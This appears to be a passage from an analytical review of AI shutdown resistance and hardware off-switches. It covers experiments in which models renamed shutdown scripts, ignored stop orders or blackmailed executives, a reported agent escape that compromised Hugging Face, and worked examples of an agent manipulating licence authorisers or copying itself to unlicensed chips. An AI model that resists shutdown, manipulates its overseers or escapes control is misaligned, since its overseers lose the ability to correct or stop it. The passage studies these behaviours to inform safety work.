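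A planted order, like the lightning strike in the off-switch game, gives the agent no information about whether its plan is good. A signature should help an agent tell real orders from planted ones, but Biyani and colleagues did not test this. Every order in their main runs was genuine, and they planted fakes only in runs where the agent could not check signatures. A model that seldom checks, such as GPT-5.6-Sol, might stop for a fake order even when it could check the signature.

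The researchers also tried the plain request to stop on 19 models, using SWE-bench tasks and no signature check. Fifteen models failed to comply no more than 10 per cent of the time, but Sonnet 5 failed 44 per cent of the time and Qwen 3.5 9B failed 78 per cent.

### An earlier test and the effect of clearer instructions

In ShutdownMod the models could disobey an order but not tamper with the off-switch. An earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, first reported in 2025, allowed tampering. As Thorstad describes it, they gave 13 models maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per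 cent of runs.

An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, and fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Researchers at Google DeepMind then built a similar test to find out why models resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

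| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown comes before every other instruction, and to comply by requesting the next problem | 100% |
| Told the same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown order arrives only after the task is finished | 100% |

Their standard was stricter than Palisade's. Any action other than immediately requesting the next problem counted as a failure, even if the model was only trying to save its answers. But some failures were more serious. Even with the advance instruction, Gemini sometimes renamed the shutdown script or tried to remove the script's permission to run.

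The researchers explained how to comply because Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept shutdown. With the full instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. The new wording both changed the priority and explained how to comply, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The experiment also left out Grok 4, the model that had been hardest to get to comply. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test.

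### Resistance, confusion or habit

The maths experiment is closer than ShutdownMod to the situation in Thornley's First Theorem, where an agent can change its chance of being shut down. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would pass all their tests.

In the maths experiment, three models interfered with shutdown about nine times in ten when nobody had told them to allow it, as the theorem predicts of agents that prefer to carry on. Adding that instruction almost eliminated the behaviour in GPT-5 and o3, so those two models give weight to what people tell them as well as to the task. These results support Thorstad's argument about requests, though less strongly for Grok 4.

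Gemini always complied once its task was finished. This is evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, but not against Russell's coffee argument, which applies only to unfinished tasks. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that the models do infer that shutdown would stop them from finishing, but that explicit instructions currently outweigh finishing the task. The commenter added that developers could not write a prompt that rules out every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers replied that a model is far less dangerous if a general instruction to put its creators' wishes first reliably overrides the task than if its goals persist whatever the prompt. The two disagree mainly about whether such instructions will keep working as models improve.

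The ShutdownMod results point more towards confusion and habit. In many of the non-compliant replies, the model doubted or misread the order, which is confusion. On SWE-bench, just over half gave no reason and mostly carried on with the work, which looks like habit. Cancelling the task also produced the least non-compliance on all three sets, which makes sense if unfinished work is what keeps the models going. In a minority of replies, the model recognised the order but put the task first, as the coffee robot would. At these rates, though, none of the seven models resembles an agent that reliably resists.

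Other experiments leave out the interrupted task, and their results are harder to explain by a habit of finishing:

- Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. Thirteen of them favoured their own side both times in more than 40 per cent of scenarios, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5 per cent.
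- In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, most models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement even when they had no explicit goal.
- In research described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models protected other models from shutdown although no prompt stressed the importance of finishing a task.

The first result is weaker evidence of self-preservation than it seems, because a model that argues for whichever side it has been given would score just as badly. Letting models reason for longer also reduced the bias, from 86 to 42 per cent in one small Qwen model. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models reason their way to self-preservation. The blackmail result is more troubling, but Anthropic could not say how much of it came from a desire to survive, from faulty reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up.

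### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the ShutdownMod models, can tell when researchers are evaluating it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that gave Fable 5.2, a newer version of another ShutdownMod model, a chance to cheat on a task. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the model's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent.

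A model's belief about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it suspects it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance on safety tests. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its performance substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. All six models in the study did worse in the tests than in comparable real use.

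Biyani and colleagues used real developers' sessions partly to make their tests harder to spot. They asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each conversation was a test. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The same two models gave a similar estimate, 0.81, for a separate set of real conversations. This makes the SWE-chat results the most realistic of the three, although the estimates don't show whether the tested models themselves believed they were being tested.

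Models can also resist shutdown because they treat the shutdown message as possibly part of the puzzle. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini raised the possibility that getting past the message was the real puzzle in 33 per cent of its failures to comply when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 89 per cent of its failures when it had been told to allow shutdown. The researchers compare this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early may assume that the announcement is part of the game.

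## How an off-switch inside a chip works

In the ShutdownMod tests, some models confirmed that a stop order had a valid signature and then carried on working. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an AI chip that would stop without the model's cooperation. The circuits that check the licence's signature would also control part of the chip's basic operation, so without a valid licence the chip would stop computing.

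### How a licence keeps the chip running

The design spreads thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, across the chip. Each block contains essential logic, which does one simple job that the rest of the chip depends on, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right according to the first digit of an address. Each block also keeps a counter, called the usage allowance, that limits how much more work it can do.

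A licence works as follows:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and exports them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key.
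5. If the signature is valid and the licence matches the current nonce, the block raises its usage allowance by a set amount.
6. The allowance falls by one with every operation the block performs.
7. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its essential logic.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that has lost power needs a new licence. The allowance is measured in operations rather than hours. A block that performs a billion operations a second would need an allowance of about 86 trillion for a day's work, and the same allowance would last two days if the chip were busy half the time.

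The nonce stops an owner from using a licence twice, since an old licence works only if the block generates the same number again. Each nonce has 128 binary digits. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block used two licences a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion licences in total. The chance that a new nonce matched any of the earlier ones would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

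The public key is part of the chip's wiring and the private key stays with the authoriser, so the main version of the block contains no secret to extract. Petrie treats everything outside the block as untrusted, including the software that carries the messages. An AI in full control of the server could not sign a new licence, and intercepting one would only bring its own shutdown closer.

### Why the chip stops when it hears nothing

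An off-switch that waits for a command works only if the command arrives. Petrie is concerned with chips that thieves or smugglers have taken, or that companies have installed where there is little oversight. The authoriser can't rely on an "off" signal reaching such a chip, because they may not know where it is, and the people holding it can shield it and keep it off the internet.

A dead man's switch avoids the problem because whoever holds the chip has to make contact. OpenAI's Control Room applies the same rule in software.

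A broken connection also stops honest owners from using their chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Longer licences protect better against outages but let a chip run longer after the authoriser decides to stop it. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, but mentions national regulators and countries that have signed an international agreement.

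### Why thousands of blocks are harder to defeat than one

The blocks are small. Most of each one is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors. A random-number generator can take as few as 70, and Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

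10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

of the chip.

In computer security an attacker normally has to succeed only once, so a defender has to stop every attack. Petrie argues that a chip full of locks reverses this. A fault in one part of a chip can spoil the whole computation, so an attacker has to get past the blocks without damaging the work they do. If an attacker could do this to any one block with 99.9 per cent reliability, the chance of getting past all 10,000 blocks would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Even then, the attacker would have unlocked only one chip, and Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips.

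This calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat the blocks one at a time. But 10,000 copies of the same circuit share any mistake in its design, and a stolen signing key would satisfy all of them at once. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip:

- One kind replaces the random number with a stored counter, in case the random-number generator is faulty.
- Another uses a secret key that it shares with the authoriser, in case quantum computers break the public-key method.
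- A third uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret binary digits, and each nonce specifies 50 of them that a valid licence must contain.

The last two do keep secrets on the chip, so each kind of block has its own weakness. An attacker would need to exploit several of these at once.

Petrie suggests protecting the signing keys by requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use them, and by giving each batch of chips a different key. If a thief obtained a batch's key, nobody could replace the matching public key in the chips already made, because it is in their wiring. Destroying the keys would permanently disable every chip that needed them, so Petrie also wants encrypted backups in several places.

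Someone could also tamper with a chip before it leaves the factory. Petrie proposes that auditors check the final design, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips.

The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend. A government would be harder to keep out, since it might take part in designing or making the chips and might know of unpublished weaknesses. Both would have physical access to the chip. An AI agent that can act only through software is in a much weaker position because it can't rewire the chip. Its best chance would be to influence the people who issue the licences.

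### Licences that need fewer changes to the chip

Petrie had earlier proposed putting the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. This would be quicker to implement because recent chips already have much of the necessary hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 has keys fused into it during manufacture, checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and can produce a report that lets another processor verify this. Petrie concedes that a sophisticated physical attack could target a firmware lock's single points of failure.

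The research organisation RAND has described a similar scheme, offline licensing, in which a GPU falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. A one-day job would then take more than three months. Ansari reports that RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks some processor features until the customer has a licence for them. So chip makers already sell hardware with licensed functions, though to earn money from willing customers rather than to keep out determined attackers.

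Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed operating licences in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In the version Ansari describes, a separate processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that a regulator periodically renews. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops.

A later proposal by Petrie, Aarne and others puts a "guarantee processor" and the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip, and can blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently if someone breaks into the enclosure.

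Ansari finds that Petrie's two designs have opposite strengths. The security blocks provide redundancy, but they are exposed across the chip, with no single boundary to protect them. A single enclosure is easier to strengthen, but the design's security depends entirely on it, and nobody has published how much routing all the chip's data through a second processor would slow it down. Ansari prefers to adapt the performance counters already in today's chips for domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and to use enclosed processors for international agreements. Existing counters are the weakest option against an adversary because engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering.

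### Slowing a chip without stopping it

A licence either allows a chip to work or doesn't. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) argues that this is too crude when nobody is sure that an AI is dangerous, because a full shutdown also interrupts every harmless job on the same chip. The paper proposes slowing AI work instead, by restricting the chip's memory.

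A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. The two phases put different demands on the L2 cache, a fast memory that the chip's cores share. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting the L2 cache to an eighth of its capacity reduced prefill performance by 80 per cent and hardly affected decode. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond reduced decode performance by 80 per cent and hardly affected prefill. An operator could therefore choose which phase to slow, or combine the two controls.

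The other two controls limit how fast data can leave the L2 cache and how often each core can use its own shared memory. All four adapt well-known chip design mechanisms, and together they need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits. After a setting changes, performance settles within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, which is well under a thousandth of a second. Lowering the chip's clock speed also works, but it slows other computing as well as AI.

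An 80 per cent cut makes the same work take five times as long. That gives people time to investigate, or forces the AI's user to switch to a weaker model to keep up the pace. The cut helps much less if the harmful step, such as sending one message, needs very little computing.

Ma and Forzani assume that the attacker may be the AI itself, with wide access to the software on its server. They put the controls where no software can reach them. Either a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority can trigger the slowdown. A signed command does nothing if someone blocks it, which is the weakness that led Petrie to a dead man's switch. A designer could get round this by combining Ma and Forzani's controls with a dead man's switch, so that the chip slows down when its licence lapses, as in RAND's scheme.

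### What Nvidia's Sentry stops

Nvidia released its own hardware safeguard, Sentry, in September 2026. The launch post, *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026), refers to recent reports from several leading AI developers that agents had broken out of their test environments and that some had misreported what they did. It compares the remedy to web browsers, which made the internet safer by isolating each page instead of trusting its code.

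The system divides the work between three kinds of processor. As Pogorelec (2026), in *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, explains, one kind runs the AI model and another runs the agent's software and tools. Sentry runs on the third, the BlueField-4, a data processing unit that handles a server's network traffic. In *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, NVIDIA (2026) describes how this gives it control over the agent:

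- The BlueField-4 sits on the agent's only path to the model, so the agent can't consult the model without going through it.
- A gateway decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules.
- A separate tool inspects the memory of the environment in which the agent runs, so Sentry doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of its own behaviour.
- AI classifiers look for signs that the agent's behaviour is drifting from its purpose.

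Nvidia says that if an agent tries to leave its software boundary, Sentry can isolate and stop it within milliseconds. This stops only the agent, while the accelerators keep running and other users can still use the model. Lacsina therefore calls Sentry a safety net "rather than a universal 'off switch'" in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*.

Sentry and Petrie's design also protect different people. The company running the agents sets Sentry's rules, so Sentry helps that company control its own agents, whereas the operating licence in Petrie's design lets an outside authoriser control the company. Sentry could stop an agent that a company had lost control of, but it would not stop a company determined to keep a dangerous agent running.

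### What exists today

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Off-switches built into chips are rated "requires R&D", which means they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Licensing that builds on the security features in current chips is rated "near-term", but a version that could resist a government with physical access to the chip also requires R&D. The ratings date from April 2026, before Sentry and the throttling study appeared.

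| Mechanism | What it affects | What sets it off | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks (Petrie) | Whole chip | Allowance runs out | Designed |
| Firmware licence | Whole chip | Licence expires | Designed, using features of existing chips |
| Licence processor | Whole chip | Certificate expires | Designed |
| Throttling (Ma and Forzani) | Speed of AI work | Detector or signed command | Simulated |
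| Sentry (Nvidia) | One agent | Agent breaks the operator's rules | Available |

Sentry is the only one of these mechanisms that customers can get today, and it does not stop the chip. The simplest way to stop somebody else's AI work is still for a cloud company to suspend their account. Ansari rates this as currently deployable, but it doesn't work on customers who own their chips or move to a provider in another country.

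Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. The whole process would take five and a half to eight years, so if work began in January 2027, it would finish between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035.

As more and faster chips were made with locks, the unlocked chips already in use would provide a shrinking share of total computing power. Petrie cites research that found the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide half of the total after ten months and less than 4 per cent after four years. It would then be hard to train a leading model on unlocked chips alone, but they could still run any model that runs on them now.

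Fewer than two dozen factories made the most advanced chips in 2023, so a few companies could put a lock into nearly all of those chips. Ansari warns that production could spread to more companies and countries in about the time it takes to develop the locks, and some of these producers may then sell chips without locks.

### Objections from chip makers and governments

These chips can exist only if chip makers agree to build them or a law compels them to. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, has opposed the idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control, which hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Sentry is consistent with that position because the customer controls it.

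One of Petrie's stated design goals is that nobody should be able to use the blocks to disable legitimate chips. Keeping no secret on the chip and splitting control of the keys both help. However, the redundancy that hinders an attacker also creates more ways for an honest owner's chip to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly halting its work, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would be faulty. Petrie expects that chip makers can find and tolerate these faults with the methods they already use for other components. That seems reasonable for manufacturing defects, but less so for a design error that appears only after the chips are in use.

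Owners may also worry that the nonces could carry information out of the chip, especially in data centres they deliberately keep disconnected. Random numbers look just like encrypted information, so an owner can't easily tell whether the chip is leaking something. This concern doesn't depend on the amount of data, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes, though 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. Outsiders would have to trust the design, the factory and the handling of the keys, and Petrie says this trust depends on detailed investigation.

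Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states will not accept another country having the power to shut down their computers. Several authors have suggested requiring a group of countries to agree before a shutdown, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Ansari therefore rates remote disablement as politically "speculative", even though the technology only "requires R&D".

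Lawmakers have so far focused on finding out where chips are and how people use them. The American, European and British rules that Ansari reviews rely on companies to report their own computing, with no independent technical check. In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exported AI chips verify their location. It did not call for an off-switch.

Verifying a chip's location is much easier than building a lock. The chip answers coded messages from servers at known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, the time each answer takes limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than a million dollars over several years. The same research describes "region locking", which would turn the location check into a dead man's switch by disabling a chip if nobody can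 verify where it is.

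## What the theorems say about a chip that stops by default

The agents in Thornley's theorems run until somebody presses a button, but Petrie's chip stops unless somebody renews its licence. Neither Thornley nor Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote about licensed chips, so the calculations below extend their models for illustration.

### What takes the place of the button

| | In the theory | On a licensed chip |
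|---|---|---|
| The order to stop | Somebody presses the button | The authoriser withholds a renewal |
| Who decides | The human | The authoriser |
| The stop itself | The agent shuts down | The usage allowance reaches zero and the chip halts |
| Disabling the switch | Jamming or removing the button | Anything that keeps the computation going, such as defeating the security blocks, winning over the authoriser or moving to an unlicensed chip |
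| If nobody does anything | The agent carries on | The agent stops |

The change of default in the last row affects which kinds of interference keep the agent running. Thornley's list of ways to interfere includes distracting people, hiding from them and blocking their access. These all work against a shutdown button because they stop people from pressing it. But if the chip needs a licence to keep running, they lead to shutdown, since an authoriser who is distracted or out of contact sends no renewal. To stay on, the agent has to get somebody to renew the licence, perhaps by deceiving or threatening them.

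In Conitzer's design for an agent whose goal is to be shut down, shutdown should be hard for a weak AI to achieve, so that it does useful work instead. A licensed chip makes shutdown easier, because the AI could interrupt its own license renewal requests.

Stopping by default helps people only while someone must decide on each renewal. If the authoriser's computers renew every licence unless somebody objects, the agent again runs until a person acts, so it can again avoid shutdown by distracting people. The authoriser would face pressure to automate renewals this way. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on what makes AI systems hard to switch off, predicts that the earliest difficulties will come from people's economic and emotional dependence on them.

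### Odds the agent cannot change

Thornley's First Theorem applies in a shutdown-influencing state, where Prevent, Leave and Cause give different chances of shutdown, *f* < *g* < *h*. Suppose a chip's lock is so secure that the chance of shutdown is 30 per cent whatever the agent does. Then *f* = *g* = *h* = 0.3, so the theorem does not apply, however strongly the agent prefers to stay on. The agent has no reason to choose Prevent, because Prevent doesn't make shutdown any less likely.

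Secure hardware would provide that equality by making a capable agent unable to change the chance that its off-switch works. Shutdown through the chip would then depend only on what people want, as it does for MuZero, the game-playing AI. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* aims for the same equality by penalising the agent for changing that chance, which makes it unwilling to do so.

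However, Thornley defines *f*, *g* and *h* as the agent's own estimates. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a well-written plea to the authoriser would cut the chance of a lapse to 20 per cent. By its own estimates, it is in a shutdown-influencing state, so it will send the plea if it prefers to carry on. The lock still works, but the agent is now trying to manipulate the authoriser.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An agent that doesn't know about a flaw in the lock has no reason to interfere until it learns of the flaw, perhaps by reading about it. It could then start interfering after years of good behaviour, without any change in its goals. Good behaviour behind a lock is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if the lock failed.

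Even a perfect lock of Petrie's kind would leave the agent some influence over timing, because the usage allowance counts operations, not hours. The agent could make an allowance last longer by working slowly or by stopping other jobs on the same chip. This would give it no extra computing, but it could wait for a new authoriser or a broken rule. An expiry date would prevent this if the chip had a tamper-proof clock.

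### When the agent can change the odds

The theorem applies again once the agent believes it can influence the authoriser, the data centre's operator, or the choice of chip. In Thornley's setting, the agent loses nothing by interfering, so it would interfere even to cut the chance of a lapse from 30 to 29 per cent.

In practice an agent has to give something up to interfere, and a good lock can make that more than it gains. Suppose the agent scores 100 for finishing a task and 0 if it is cut off. With a 30 per cent chance of a lapse, its expected score is 70. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would raise the score to 90, so the agent would give up as much as 20 points to do it. If the lock let it cut the chance only to 29 per cent, it would give up at most 1 point.

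Thornley's idea of using impatient agents works only if tampering requires a bigger sacrifice than an agent would make. Thousands of security blocks would help meet this condition, because each attempt would take more resources and be less likely to succeed.

The people who issue the licences are harder to secure. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue for controlling AI through secure hardware, but expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They add that giving a small group too much power makes it a target. The licence issuers would be such a group, and splitting the signing keys among several parties would at least force the AI to manipulate more people.

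### Delay, and a third outcome

Two of Thornley's assumptions do not fit a licensed chip. One is that the agent shuts down immediately. Petrie suggests licences that last for days. An authoriser who decides to stop an agent an hour after renewing a three-day licence may therefore have to wait another 71 hours, or longer if the chip is partly idle.

The theorem still works if the button counts as pressed when the chip's allowance reaches zero, because the chip halts at that moment. But the agent then has up to three days to interfere after people have decided to stop it. If renewals usually arrive every morning, the agent would also learn from a missing one that a stop may be coming.

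The other assumption is that the agent either shuts down or carries on where it is. An agent on a licensed chip may also be able to continue somewhere else. Suppose again that the task is worth 100 points and the licence has a 30 per cent chance of lapsing whatever the agent does. The agent can try to place a copy of itself on an unlicensed machine, but it loses 5 points by trying. The attempt works half the time, and the copy's slower work is worth 60 points if the original chip's licence lapses. Trying therefore adds an expected 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9 points, which is more than the 5 lost, so the agent tries to copy itself.

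The lock has worked perfectly in this example, and *f*, *g* and *h* are all equal. But they measure the chance that the chip stops, while the agent cares about the chance that its work stops everywhere. This is true even if the agent doesn't regard the copy as itself, as long as it wants the work done.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) criticises shutdown models for this kind of omission. They usually treat the chance of shutdown as fixed, or as the result of near-term interactions between people and the AI. The paper's example is an AI that moves key industry into space to depend less on infrastructure that people control. Escaping to an unlicensed server would be much easier than moving industry into space.

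*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that authorities need to know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. Licensed chips would partly remove this need, since they stop wherever they are, but somebody would still have to find the unlicensed ones. Making unlicensed chips scarce would also weaken the agent's incentive to copy itself. If the copy's work were worth 20 instead of 60, copying would add only 3 points and still subtract 5, so the agent would stay where it was.

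### How many accidental lapses a helpful agent will tolerate

The off-switch game gives a different kind of result because the robot's only goal is to do what is good for the human. In the earlier example, the robot's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so acting at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting for a rational human to decide has an expected value of 8.

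Now suppose the robot needs a licence to carry out the plan but could bypass the lock. The licence lapses at random with probability *q*, through a broken connection or a clerical error, and a lapse destroys the plan's whole value. If nobody judges the plan, tolerating the lock is worth 4(1 − *q*), which is less than 4 whenever *q* is above zero. If a rational human also judges the plan, tolerating the lock is worth 8(1 − *q*), which is more than 4 only if *q* is below one half.

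| Chance of an accidental lapse | Tolerate the lock, nobody judges | Tolerate the lock, rational human judges | Get round the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The limit is as high as one half only because the human's judgement doubles the value of the plan. If the robot thinks the bad version has a probability of just 0.01, her judgement raises the value from 9.7 to 9.9, and the robot tolerates only about a 2 per cent chance of a lapse. A licensing system that fails on one day in a thousand would exceed that limit on a 30-day job, because it would have a 3 per cent chance of failing at least once.

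So unreliable licensing is a safety problem as well as a nuisance to customers. It gives a well-meaning agent a reason to bypass the lock, and an agent that has learned to bypass it for its user's benefit can do so for other reasons. Satellite links and other backups would reduce this incentive. Saving the agent's work would also reduce it, because an accidental lapse would then only delay the plan. If a lapse destroyed a tenth of the plan's value instead of all of it, the confident robot would tolerate lapses up to about 20 per cent of the time.

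### A missing licence is not a request

Thorstad argues that a request to stop gives the agent evidence of danger and appeals to its respect for people. But when a licence fails to arrive, the agent can't tell whether the authoriser refused to issue it or the connection failed.

In 100 plans like the one above, with a 10 per cent chance of an outage, the authoriser refuses all 20 bad plans and outages stop 8 of the 80 good ones. Carrying out all 28 unlicensed plans would lose an average of 11.4 points per plan, because 20 of them are bad. A helpful agent that could still get round the lock at this stage would therefore stay stopped.

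If the authoriser sent signed refusals, the agent would have a reason to get round the lock whenever it heard nothing. Outages would block 2 of the refusals, so 18 would arrive and 10 plans would get no answer. Of those 10 plans, 8 are good, and carrying out all 10 would gain an average of 4 points per plan. This resembles the examples in which Garber and colleagues found that better information could make an AI defer less.

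A signed refusal also gives advance warning to an agent that might resist, possibly days before its allowance runs out. It is safer for the notice to arrive just before the chip halts, but that would leave too little time for an agent that needs to shut down cleanly.

Designs that make agents accept shutdown may not make them accept a lapse either. Thornley's POST agents might use resources to prevent a lapse that came without their shutdown signal, just as they might to prevent a power cut. Utility indifference compensates an agent only when its own shutdown button is pressed. Designers would have to train agents to treat a lapse as shutdown, or make sure that the shutdown signal came before the lapse.

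### The chip checks permission and not purpose

A security block checks whether the chip may compute, but has no information about what the computation is for. The chip adds two numbers the same way whether the sum is used to forecast rain or to plan a theft. Ma and Forzani explain that this matters more for AI than for ordinary software because conventional access control assumes that an accountable person started every process. Permission for the user therefore covers the process too. That reasoning fails when an AI's aims differ from its user's.

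The renewal requests don't help the authoriser either, because they consist of random numbers. If the authoriser has no other information, its decisions can't depend on whether the agent's plan is good. In the off-switch game, the robot then learns nothing about its plan from a refusal, so it never does better by tolerating the lock.

A recent incident shows how much damage agents could do on chips with valid licences. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. OpenAI was running the test, so it presumably would have held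 valid licences for its chips. An authoriser issuing daily licences might have renewed them several times before anyone knew of a reason to refuse.

Monitoring can supply some of the missing information. As Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But monitoring also misses attacks. In ten trials of Anthropic's monitoring, 20 of 40 simulated attacks were never caught, and only 8 were caught every time.

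Petrie suggests that future security blocks could use a more specific licence, one that permits only particular model weights or approved jobs. This would stop a thief from running a different model, but an approved model could still misbehave during an approved job. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the similar problem of states checking that their rivals run only permitted work, and warns that somebody might find ways to defeat the monitoring. Even the suspicion that someone could defeat it might undermine an agreement.

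In the most ambitious version, proposed by Tegmark and Omohundro, the chip would run a program only after checking a mathematical proof that the program meets a safety specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and they cite a general proof checker that takes only 300 lines of code. The hard part is writing a specification that rules out the harms people care about. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most of the programs would not be neural networks, because those are too messy to verify, so their proposal would replace today's models with a different kind of software.

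How much information the chip needs depends on what people want to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) favours building the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, which it calls an "off switch", and then probably using it for a long halt. A lock that only checks permission works well for stopping everything on a chip, but poorly for finding the one dangerous job among thousands of harmless ones.

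### Whether a lock can replace corrigibility

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that good hardware can protect people whatever an AI's goals are. They compare secure hardware to a law of physics, since no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find.

The *f* = *g* = *h* result supports part of this. If nothing the agent does can affect whether it stops, its preferences about stopping don't matter. But the guarantee covers only what somebody has specified and proved. Petrie's lock would at best guarantee that a chip without a licence stops computing. It would not ensure that the authoriser refuses a licence at the right time, that the agent behaves well until the licence lapses, or that no other chip can run the agent.

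An AI that can talk to people may persuade them to help it get out, as with Conitzer's sandboxes. The authoriser may also rely on the AI's own account of its work when deciding whether to renew. Corrigibility includes honesty towards overseers, so it would help the authoriser make better decisions.

The opposite view is that a sufficiently capable AI would make the hardware irrelevant. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book If Anyone Builds It, says that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it could escape. By the time anyone noticed, it might be running in a hostile state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. *Un-unpluggability* likewise says that licensing computing power is probably "too little too late" once an AI is replicating on its own.

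The argument about hiding applies to licences as well as buttons, because an authoriser that suspects nothing will keep renewing. To benefit from the default, the authoriser would have to demand evidence of safety before each renewal, instead of waiting for evidence of danger. The argument about escape is less decisive, because it assumes that the AI can find enough chips that work without a licence. That is true today, but if most powerful chips had locks before the escape, a stolen chip would stop when its allowance ran out. Smaller copies of the AI might still run on ordinary computers, with less computing power.

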